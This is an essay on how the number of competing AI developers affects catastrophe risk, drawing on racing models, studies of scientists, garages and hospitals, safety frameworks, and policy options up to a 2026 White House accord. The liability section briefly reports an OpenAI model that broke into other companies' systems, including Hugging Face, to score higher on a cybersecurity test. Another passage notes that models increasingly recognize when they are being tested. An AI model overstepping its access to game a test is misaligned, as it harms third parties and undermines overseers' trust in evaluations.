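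The 6 percent for a common rule is also optimistic, because it requires every developer to take almost six years over work they could do in 18 months. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47 percent. The rule must also cover everyone. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind and ignores the rule. After about 13.6 months, it would overtake developers that kept to 0.06 percent. The best constant share that would keep them ahead is 2.5 percent, which gives a worldwide risk of 57 percent, compared with 80 percent if everyone raced. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first developer finishes. If the rival's work stayed dangerous after that, the risks would be 83 and 99 percent respectively.

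### If each newcomer brings its own danger

In Gan's main version, the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. This resembles the case in which all developers fail for the same reason. Gan chose this assumption to isolate how competition changes behavior, and also considered a version in which each developer adds its own danger.

In that version, the hurdle is 7.5 percent a month with two developers, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. It falls after the third developer because each one's chance of winning shrinks, while the danger from its own work doesn't. A fourth developer therefore makes the others slow down. Gan found that total risk still rises with every developer from one to five. Interpolating between Gan's published results gives approximate figures:

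| Developers | Each one's share of computing spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 43% | 83% |
| 5 | 34% | 87% |

If the four developers had all stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have been about 84 percent, so slowing down offsets little of the risk the newcomer adds. This result comes from particular numbers, and Gan doesn't claim that it holds in general.

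In this version, the number of developers still affects the risk of catastrophe when a speed limit binds everyone. If three developers create a 6 percent risk at a given speed, six would create a risk of nearly 12 percent at the same speed.

### When one developer slows down

Suppose one of the three racing developers adopts the 0.06 percent share alone. Its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Milder restraint gives a similar result. If one developer cuts its share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

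Most of the improvement comes from the careful developer's own work becoming safer. If its rivals hadn't reacted, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent. They react because each now has almost an even chance of winning, so they have less to gain from speed relative to what they would lose in a catastrophe. With a smaller prize, a little restraint by one developer would make the others speed up. The main case is exactly on the boundary, where small changes by one developer don't affect its rivals, so a careful developer in the model has little reason to expect others to follow.

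Gan found that complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If developers published every capability finding immediately, nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also make all the others' models more capable, so each developer would be responsible for all of the danger instead of only part of it. Developers would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, with a risk of catastrophe of about 6 percent.

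Real publication is slower and less complete than the model assumes. Delaying publication or keeping some research private gives a developer a head start. Published findings also help foreign rivals. The model also treats three developers that share everything as progressing no faster than one developer working alone at the same rate. In practice, sharing would save them from repeating each other's experiments, so they might put less effort into research and still reach dangerous capabilities sooner than Gan calculates.

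### More safety research, and where the model breaks down

Developers in the model can't choose what share of their computing power goes to safety. Gan fixed the share because serving customers earns them nothing, so they would otherwise move all the computing power used for customers into safety. Raising everyone's safety share from 5 to 25 percent reduces the risk with three racing developers from 75 to 54 percent. They respond by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, which is all that remains. Under a common rule, the same safety share gives a risk of 4 percent. This suggests that safety audits, including those in the White House accord of September 2026, are limited in what they can achieve without a limit on speed.

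More productive safety research has a similar effect. If developers learned 25 percent more from each month of safety research, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the original speed. But they would race faster, so the risk would only fall to 66 percent.

Some settings have no solution of the kind Gan describes. If full-speed development takes less than about 13 months instead of 18, no value of κ makes three developers settle at 50 percent. The same total danger then falls within fewer months, so finishing quickly avoids more of it. In a nine-month period, a developer whose rivals spent 50 percent would do better by either nearly stopping or racing as fast as possible. If κ stays at 0.075, all three race at the maximum and the risk is 77 percent.

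The calculation also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, because the danger is then too small to hold developers back to 50 percent, even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for this kind of catastrophe. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so the figure for Gan's model should be higher. But anyone who thinks the full-speed risk is below the threshold can't use the calibrated results for two, three and four developers.

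The model also assumes that each developer chooses one speed for the whole period, so developers can't slow down after a warning or respond when a rival speeds up, as the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can. The developers are identical, so the model can't show whether a particular newcomer is more careful than its competitors.

The most important assumption is that delay gives developers time to learn how to make AI safer. If safety research taught them nothing, waiting would only prolong the danger from existing models, and V would be negative at every speed. Neither racing developers nor an industry under a common rule would slow down, so adding a competitor wouldn't speed anyone up. As Gan noted in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

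## Look for evidence that more rivals means less care

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can compare how often they occur with three developers versus eight. Evidence from other fields is a partial substitute. Scientists, garages and hospitals also have rivals and can cut corners, and researchers have found ways to measure how careful some of them are.

If the most crowded research topics have the most errors, rivalry may have made people rush, or the topics may be both popular and difficult, so a simple comparison can mislead. A good test needs the number of rivals to vary for a reason unrelated to the quality of the work, and a measure of care that doesn't just reflect how hard or important the work is.

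### Racing to solve a protein

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets more credit. Journals require teams to deposit each structure in a public database, which scores its quality on objective measures such as how much detail the data show. Hill and Stein used facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the organism it came from, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. They then compared proteins with high predicted citations to those with low predicted citations.

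About 10 percent of the promising proteins had two teams working on them at once, compared with 6 percent of the less promising ones. Teams also finished the promising proteins faster, and the quality of their work was lower. But the quality might have been lower because promising proteins are harder to solve. To check, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to race. The quality of their work also fell as proteins became more promising, but by less than half as much as it did for other teams. The difference between the two declines is the best estimate of competition's effect on quality.

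| Comparison | Time to completion | Quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and unpromising proteins | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| The same, after subtracting the change in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human proteins and those of other species | 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |
| Proteins with and without an observed race | 5 months shorter | 0.02 lower, which could be chance |

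Human proteins attract more teams because of their medical uses, and they are, if anything, slightly simpler than others. The last row fits the theory poorly, since structures of proteins that two teams raced to solve were hardly worse than the rest. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that observed races are a poor measure of this fear. Their survey partly supports this. Structural biologists put the chance of a rival at 57 percent for a project of middling importance and 72 percent for an important one, but only about 8 percent of the competitive teams' structures were in an observed race.

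In an experiment within the survey, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some at random that they almost certainly had a rival and others that they almost certainly didn't. Those with a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks, though the drop was 5 to 10 percent for repeating the main experiment or running additional ones. More than 8,000 scientists across ten fields gave broadly similar answers. The question was hypothetical, and only about one in ten of those invited replied. Still, because Hill and Stein assigned the rivals at random, the difficulty of the project can't explain the difference.

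Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 a structure. Repeating the work would not undo a catastrophe, so the same amount of haste could do far more harm in AI.

### Coming second is less costly than scientists think

Rivals made these scientists hurry even though their field is far from winner-take-all. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein examined 1,611 races in which both teams had finished before either published. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning one, or 44 percent of the pair's total. Losing also had a lasting effect, with scientists on the losing teams receiving 20 percent fewer citations to their later work.

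The scientists Hill and Stein surveyed expected much worse. They guessed that the loser would get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, or 29 percent of the two papers' total. They also thought they had a 27 percent chance of being beaten between submitting a paper and publishing it, when the true figure was about 3 percent.

AI developers might make the same mistake. A developer that wrongly believes second place is worthless will rush anyway, so evidence about how runners-up fare could reduce the pressure to rush a little, at almost no cost.

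### Garages that pass too many cars

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete by charging less. But drivers want to pass, and those who failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so with each additional garage, roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until there were five or six.

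Places with many garages might simply have had better-maintained cars. Two further comparisons make that unlikely:

- Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when other garages were nearby.
- The rules made it easier to hide a fault in cars from model year 2000 or earlier. For those cars, each additional garage raised the pass rate by 0.25 points. For newer cars it made almost no difference.

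Bennett and colleagues concluded that new garages lead the race to the bottom, but their estimates support this only in areas with many garages. With no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was about 1 percentage point lower than an established one's. Each nearby rival raised a new garage's pass rate by 0.22 points more than it raised an established garage's. By these estimates, new garages were more lenient only if they had at least five rivals nearby, and the average garage had 1.6.

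Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found a similar pattern among carmakers, with more cheating where competition was fiercer. The study used emissions measured on the road because Volkswagen had built cars that could recognize a laboratory test. But cooperation between carmakers didn't guarantee care. Three German companies agreed to limit the size of the tanks that hold an exhaust-cleaning fluid, which left more trunk space and produced more pollution.

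### Hospitals that improve

In English hospitals, by contrast, more competition led to better care. *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper and colleagues, 2015) relies on the central government's control over which public hospitals open and close. Governments rarely close a hospital where they expect a tight election, so politically marginal areas have more hospitals for a reason unrelated to hospital quality. An earlier version of the study found that one more rival raised a hospital's management score by a third of a standard deviation and cut deaths among emergency heart-attack patients by 10.7 percent. These estimates could be too high if governments also helped marginal areas in other ways, such as by giving their hospitals more money.

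The National Elf Service, a British website that summarizes health research, pointed out that this requires that patients can judge hospitals and choose between them. That probably explains much of the difference from the garages. A patient wants a careful hospital, but a driver with a dirty car wants a careless inspector, and the people who breathe the fumes have no say in which garage the driver uses.

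AI has some of both. Customers want a model that doesn't delete their files or invent legal cases, so competition should improve that kind of safety. For catastrophic risk, the garages are probably the better comparison, because few customers can tell how well a developer guards against losing control of its models, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Some customers even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

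### Safety promises that depend on rivals

AI developers have put in writing that their precautions depend on what others do. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out which safeguards a model would need at each level of danger, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, traced how the policy's treatment of competitors changed.

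| Version | Anthropic's starting point | How rivals could change it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Loosen them only in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a clearly bad actor |
| October 2024 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Loosen them if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Keep existing safeguards, with no general promise to pause | Strengthen them if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |

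OpenAI added a clause like the second to its own framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still contains promises to delay, but only for models that could replace all its researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If no competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises to hold such a model back until it has a strong safety case. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk, it promises to match their precautions, delaying if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the danger described in the racing models, and in that case Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

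The second promise gets weaker as more developers join, because it depends on all rivals meeting the standard. If each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of meeting it, the chance that all of them do is 64 percent with two rivals but only 13 percent with nine.

### Why this doesn't isolate the effect of rivals

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for the 2026 change. An executive told TIME that promises to act alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

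But Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that would apply to a company with no rivals. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. One company might also be unable to provide some safeguards, including a level of security against the most capable states that the research organization RAND called "currently not possible". A company also has an interest in blaming its competitors. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so the change may have affected its wording more than its behavior.

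Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and says it hasn't faced the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others carry on. The clauses are therefore statements, like the scientists' survey answers, rather than records of behavior, like the garages' test results.

Testing time is closer to a measure of actual care. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, which could be true. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testing has become harder because models more often recognize when they are being tested. Testers may therefore learn less in the same number of days.

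Individual decisions to delay or restrict a model give mixed evidence on whether more rivals means less care. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, when it had few serious competitors. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Those cases fit the idea that rivals make it harder for a developer to hold back. But in 2025, with many more rivals, several developers added safeguards to new models after tests couldn't rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks that year. From the trend alone, someone could conclude that more developers had led to more care.

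Over the same years, models became more capable, governments passed laws, and the public paid more attention, so neither conclusion is safe. A better test would use delays that have nothing to do with safety. Suppose a late delivery of chips holds up one developer's release by three months. If its competitors then test their own models for longer than they had planned, rivalry was probably shortening the tests. Only developers have the records to check this.

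### Joining the race to make it safer

Some founders entered because they worried about safety. OpenAI's founders wrote in their 2015 announcement that the field needed a leading institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first, and to help it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company on similar reasoning. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, said when he launched xAI in 2023 that an AI trying to understand the universe would find humanity too interesting to harm. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would make a single product and shield its work from commercial pressure.

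So people who had helped build OpenAI, itself an attempt at a safer developer, went on to found three more. Founders can use this reason for entry again each time they lose confidence in the existing developers, so it doesn't obviously limit how many there will be.

Some evidence supports the claim that a careful entrant raises standards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies now use similar filters to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require published frameworks. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, criticizes the 2026 changes but credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their frameworks.

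But governments were pushing in the same direction. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, so many of the frameworks might exist even without Anthropic's example. Imitation can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the end of Anthropic's pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

A careful entrant can offset the risk it adds by persuading other developers to be more careful. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a newcomer with a 1 percent chance joins them. If nobody else changes, the total risk rises from 5.9 to 6.8 percent. To offset its own risk, the newcomer would have to persuade each of the others to cut theirs by about a sixth, to 1.67 percent. With seven existing developers, each would need to cut its risk by only about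 7 percent, because more developers would be making cuts. The newcomer would need more influence than this if its arrival also made the others hurry.

Anthropic may have had that much influence on the others' safeguards, but nobody has measured it. Nobody has measured how much sooner OpenAI or Google releases models because of Anthropic either, though it is clearly a serious competitor. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic raised written standards, but weak evidence that it made the world safer on balance.

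A careful company would find it harder to justify entering now than Anthropic did in 2021. Other developers already have safety frameworks to copy, so the company would need to show them something new, such as a safety method that works better and costs no more. Otherwise, its entry would mostly add risk.

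## Compare ways to limit the number or the speed of developers

A government can prevent excess entry by charging firms to enter. In the Cournot market where seven firms entered and three would have been best, each firm's profit before the fee is 3.00 if there are three firms and 1.56 if there are four. Any fee between those two figures leaves exactly three firms. The fee is a transfer from the firms to the government, so it doesn't reduce total surplus. With three firms instead of seven, total surplus rises from 24.5 to 27.

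If each firm also imposes an expected catastrophe cost of 1 on people outside the market, the best number of firms falls to two.

| Firms | Profit of each | Surplus before catastrophe | Expected catastrophe cost | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.00 | 23.00 | 1 | 22.00 |
| 2 | 6.11 | 26.44 | 2 | 24.44 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 27.00 | 3 | 24.00 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 26.72 | 4 | 22.72 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 24.50 | 7 | 17.50 |

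A fee of 1, equal to the harm, would leave four firms. It charges each firm for the danger it creates but not for the profit it takes from its rivals. Leaving only two would require a fee between 3.00 and 6.11.

The government could instead regulate what firms do and let anyone enter. Suppose a safety rule costs each firm 0.5 and prevents 90 percent of the harm. The next table compares the policies when an unregulated firm's expected harm is 1 and when it is 10.

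| Policy | Firms, if harm is 1 | Total for society | Firms, if harm is 10 | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 17.5 | 7 | −45.5 |
| Fee equal to the harm | 4 | 22.7 | 1 | 13.0 |
| Best number of firms | 2 | 24.4 | 1 | 13.0 |
| Safety rule, free entry | 5 | 23.1 | 5 | 18.6 |
| Safety rule and best number | 2 | 25.2 | 2 | 23.4 |

If the harm is small, choosing the right number of firms does slightly better than the rule. If the harm is large, five firms under the rule do better than one firm without it, as long as the rule prevents at least 79 percent of the harm. So for AI, the choice between limiting the number of developers and limiting their behavior depends on how dangerous they are and how well a rule would work.

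### Fees and licences

A regulator would struggle to set the right fee for AI developers, because it would need to know how much each additional developer could expect to earn. In the example, a fee above 6.11 leaves a monopoly. Without the catastrophe cost, the monopoly produces a surplus of 23, which is worse than the result with seven firms and no fee. With the catastrophe cost, even the monopoly is better than seven firms, so overcharging is a less serious mistake when the product is dangerous.

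A regulator that issues three licences doesn't need to know the firms' profits. But each licence is worth 3.00 to its holder, and firms might spend nearly that much lobbying for one. An auction would turn this spending into public revenue, as in Fullerton and McAfee's research contests. The firms that expect to earn the most would bid the most, though, and they may be the ones that plan to move fastest.

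In June 2026, Amodei proposed rules closer to licensing each model than licensing each company. He wants the United States to regulate frontier AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The government would require technical testing and could block a dangerous release, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Anyone could still enter under this plan, but the tests might work like an entry fee. If testing a model cost $50 million, a company with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the test, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half. Exempting start-ups would remove that barrier but weaken the protection, since a small company can also build a dangerous model.

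Foreign developers can ignore a country's fees and licences unless they want to sell there. The closest equivalent to an entry fee for them is a restriction on the chips they can buy.

### Mergers and stepping aside

Race models suggest that mergers can sometimes make developers less hasty. But if the seven firms in the Cournot example merged into three, each would make a profit of 3.00 and a newcomer could make 1.56, so new firms would enter until there were seven again. Mergers reduce the number of developers for long only if entry is difficult. xAI reached the top three within 17 months, so entry wasn't difficult enough to stop a founder with a lot of money.

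Firms also have little reason to merge first. If two of the three firms merged and saved one set-up cost, their combined profit would rise only from 6.00 to 6.11. The remaining rival's profit would more than double, from 3.00 to 6.11, so each firm would rather let the other two merge.

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project and start helping it, which would remove a competitor without a merger. Under its charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. The timing makes sense because a race is probably most dangerous near the end. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough, and leads have been so short that several developers, including OpenAI, could meet the two-year test at once. Its investors might also object. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating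 ambition*, mentions reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

Shared investors can have an effect similar to a merger's, but weaker. An investor with equal stakes in two developers gains nothing when one takes profit from the other. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon each have large stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that their chief executives have said they are comfortable letting others lead at the frontier. But both companies have teams that seem to be working on frontier models, and the managers of Anthropic and OpenAI, not these investors, decide how fast to go.

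### One project instead of several

The most extreme merger would put frontier AI development into a single joint or public project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) assesses this idea. A single project would end the race between Western developers and wouldn't have to repeat experiments that a rival had already tried.

A single project might also be easier to protect from theft. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of losing a dangerous model to thieves. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses a model is 41 percent. A single project would be safer even if its chance were 30 percent. But it would attract more determined thieves, and its models might be more dangerous in their hands.

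A single Western project would still have to race against China. By pooling the companies' chips and researchers, it might also move faster than any company does now, which could alarm the Chinese government into speeding up. Hadshar and Davidson were uncertain how a single project would affect racing and security. They tentatively opposed it, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

Their worry about power is hard to answer. Whoever ran the only project would control the most capable AI systems, and nobody else would have comparable systems to resist or expose an abuse. Making the project government-run wouldn't solve this, since the government might misuse it too. A single project would also mean that researchers who object to what it is doing couldn't resign and continue frontier work elsewhere, as they can when there are several developers.

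A narrower joint project could avoid some of this. Developers could share safety research or a testing center while keeping their models separate. That would prevent some wasteful repetition, though each developer would still have a reason to hurry.

### What having few developers costs everyone else

Customers in the Cournot example gain 24.5 with seven firms and 14.2 with two, so a limit that made society better off overall would leave them much worse off. Having few developers also means fewer independent decisions about what to try. One company can run teams with different methods, as Sah and Stiglitz pointed out, but a single group of managers may reject the method that would have worked. If everyone depends on the same model, its hidden flaws affect them all.

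Frazier (2026) argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* that these harms are large and predictable. His main example is the American telegraph, which Western Union came to dominate by taking over its rivals. In the 1880s, a ten-word telegram cost 38 cents in the United States and a twenty-word telegram cost 25 cents in England, so Americans paid about three times as much per word. Attempts to regulate the company mostly failed, and some strengthened its position. Frazier adds that strict rules can create a similar problem by favoring established products over new ones that may be safer.

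He would make entry easier by opening government data, paying for shared research on problems such as reliable training, and building public computing centers. The effect on waste depends on whether these measures lower the true cost of entry or shift it to taxpayers. In the Cournot example, if the government pays three-quarters of each firm's set-up cost of 1, fifteen firms enter and surplus falls from 24.5 to 16.9, because taxpayers now pay for most of the duplication. If shared research instead reduces the true set-up cost to 0.25, fifteen firms also enter, but surplus rises to 28.1. However, if each firm also adds an expected catastrophe loss of 1, surplus is 13.1 with the lower set-up cost and 17.5 without it.

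Frazier concedes that having many developers may make loss of control or the theft of a model more likely. He replies that those harms are only possible, whereas stagnation under a few companies is guaranteed. "Guaranteed" is too strong, because prices for a given quality of AI have fallen sharply with only about ten developers near the frontier. Americans also got the telephone eventually, while a large enough catastrophe might be irreversible. Frazier also expects customers to prefer safer models. They probably will when they are the ones at risk, but New York's drivers did not choose strict garages to protect other people from pollution.

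His argument is much stronger against having one or two developers than against having eight. In the example, customers lose 1.0 when the number of firms falls from seven to six, and 6.2 when it falls from two to one. The danger of concentrated power probably also grows faster as fewer firms remain.

### Taxing the winner

Frank and Cook's remedy for overcrowded contests was a higher tax on top incomes. An ordinary tax on profits wouldn't keep firms out of the Cournot market, because a firm that expects any profit before a 50 percent tax still expects some after it. The tax has to fall on earnings before firms subtract their set-up cost, and a rate between 61 and 75 percent would then leave three firms. An income tax discourages aspiring actors in this way because they can't deduct the wages they give up while trying to become famous. Companies can usually deduct research costs once they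 have profits, so an income tax does less to discourage AI developers.

A tax on all AI profits might not slow the race either. In Gan's model with three developers, each gets 1 if there is no catastrophe, and the winner gets another 3. If the government took half of everything, a developer would have half as much to gain by hurrying but also half as much to lose in a catastrophe, so it would go just as fast. If it took only half of the winner's additional 3, racing developers would accept a month's delay whenever it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 5.75 percentage points, instead of 8.25.

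A windfall clause has a similar purpose. A developer promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, which, as Bova and colleagues showed, can make losing less painful for its rivals. Developers might agree to this now, while each is unlikely to win and so expects to give away little. It would be harder to make a winner with enormous profits keep its word. A foreign winner that never signed would owe nothing, and a developer that wants power or fame more than money would race anyway. A clause that left the winner too little would also discourage useful research, as in the patent race where nobody entered if the winner kept only a tenth of the value.

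### Making developers pay for accidents

Liability, the legal duty to compensate victims, sets no limit on the number of developers but rewards careful ones. A developer that creates an expected harm of 0.2 pays less than one that creates 1. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called for "robust legal liability" among other measures.

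Liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A court could put a value on that kind of damage. But a company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of harm could pay at most a tenth of it, and would pay nothing if the disaster destroyed the courts. The company therefore has a reason to ignore the harm it couldn't be made to pay for when deciding how careful to be.

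Requiring insurance would help, but only up to the amount an insurer could cover. Courts could also make developers pay extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been far worse, so that developers would pay for some of the danger before a catastrophe. Judges would have to estimate how bad each accident might have been, which is hard for AI because nobody has seen the worst case. A foreign developer without assets in the victims' country might pay nothing.

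### A speed limit for everyone

In Gan's model, a rule that applies to all developers greatly reduces catastrophe risk because it removes the fear that a rival will use a delay to get ahead. In practice, a regulator needs something to measure. Limits on training computation are fairly easy to check but would miss models that advance the frontier with less computation. Limits on how much AI research developers may delegate to AI would address the danger more directly but would be harder to verify.

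Developers also have to catch cheating. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists the conditions Anthropic set out for a joint pause. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop together, check that the others had stopped, and agree beforehand on what would start and end the pause and who would decide. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked every developer to stop large training runs for six months, without providing for any of these conditions. No developer paused, although tens of thousands of people signed the letter.

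Rivals abroad limit how long a domestic rule can last. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) put Chinese open models four months behind the leading American ones. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers kept their current pace, the lead would disappear in eight months. At 80 percent of full speed, it would last 20 months. These estimates may be too short, because Chinese developers train partly on American models' answers and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly.

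Amodei accepts this limit. In his September essay, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments, so he also wants talks with China. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought the easiest agreement would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected shared testing before release to be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself to be the hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other.

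The comparison with arms control is only partly convincing. Satellites could count missile silos, but software research is much easier to hide. Still, a modest limit could help even if neither side fully trusted the other, since a little undetected cheating would leave both slower than in a full race.

### The campaign to pace the frontier

The public campaign for a speed limit began among the developers' own staff. The petition they signed in July asked the US government only to help build the tools for slowing AI down in case that became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. OpenAI had recently paused training because of the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman said afterward that society might need time to adapt to new capabilities, according to Axios.

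On September 12, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals responded the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, and Altman agreed early that afternoon. By evening, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed the direction but said the details needed work.

Amodei's plan had three parts. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access that employees have, including offices, badges and laptops. Developers in democracies would agree, with the help of governments, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

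Outside evaluators can make a developer's promise to slow down believable, but they don't slow anyone down. The second part would slow developers down, and it needed either a law or permission for competitors to work together.

What the White House produced on September 29 was much weaker. President Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and with OpenAI's president. The companies agreed to:

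- set up strong internal safety controls;
- have an independent outside auditor check whether the controls work;
- create a board committee to review the findings of internal and external auditors.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the accord includes protections against models getting into systems they shouldn't. Trump called it "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The text allows for some of these steps to become law.

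The accord limits neither the number of developers nor their speed. Some of its steps repeat what the companies were already doing or had promised, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Audits could help by finding faults that a hurried company missed, but a company that fails one breaks no law. Amodei called the accord "a start." On the same day, Trump said he would never stifle AI's growth and asked why he should cooperate much with China when America was leading. The week before, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't slow either country down.

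### Whom would a limit protect?

Many critics thought the companies wanted protection from competition. Doctorow argued that customers can switch between chatbots at almost no cost, so each company has to keep spending on better models to keep its customers. A pact to stop competing would save them money, but it would be illegal, and Chinese open models would still take their business. In his view, talk of dangerous AI is a way to get the government to solve both problems.

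In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported critics' concern that a slowdown would strengthen the leaders just as others were trying to catch up. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily and said that if they didn't, their proposal was an attempt to capture the regulators.

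The Tullock contest supports part of this criticism. With a prize of 100, five contestants each spend 16 and have an expected profit of 4 before entry costs. If they all agreed to spend 8, their expected profit would rise to 12 each. Developers can therefore gain from a joint slowdown even if there is no danger.

But higher profits would attract new developers. If entering costs 4 and everyone has to keep to the limit of 8, eight contestants enter instead of five. The original five would then want a barrier to entry as well. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to this combination, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

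Whether a speed limit protects the leaders depends on its form. If every developer may improve its models by at most 10 percent a year, the ranking stays the same, so Allyn's critics are right to worry about this kind of rule. But if the limit applies only above a certain level of capability, others can catch up. A developer at 80 percent of the leader's level that improves by 50 percent a year would catch up with a leader held to 10 percent in about nine months. That would concern Anthropic's shareholders. It would also bring more developers to the dangerous level, which is an argument against exempting the smaller ones for long.

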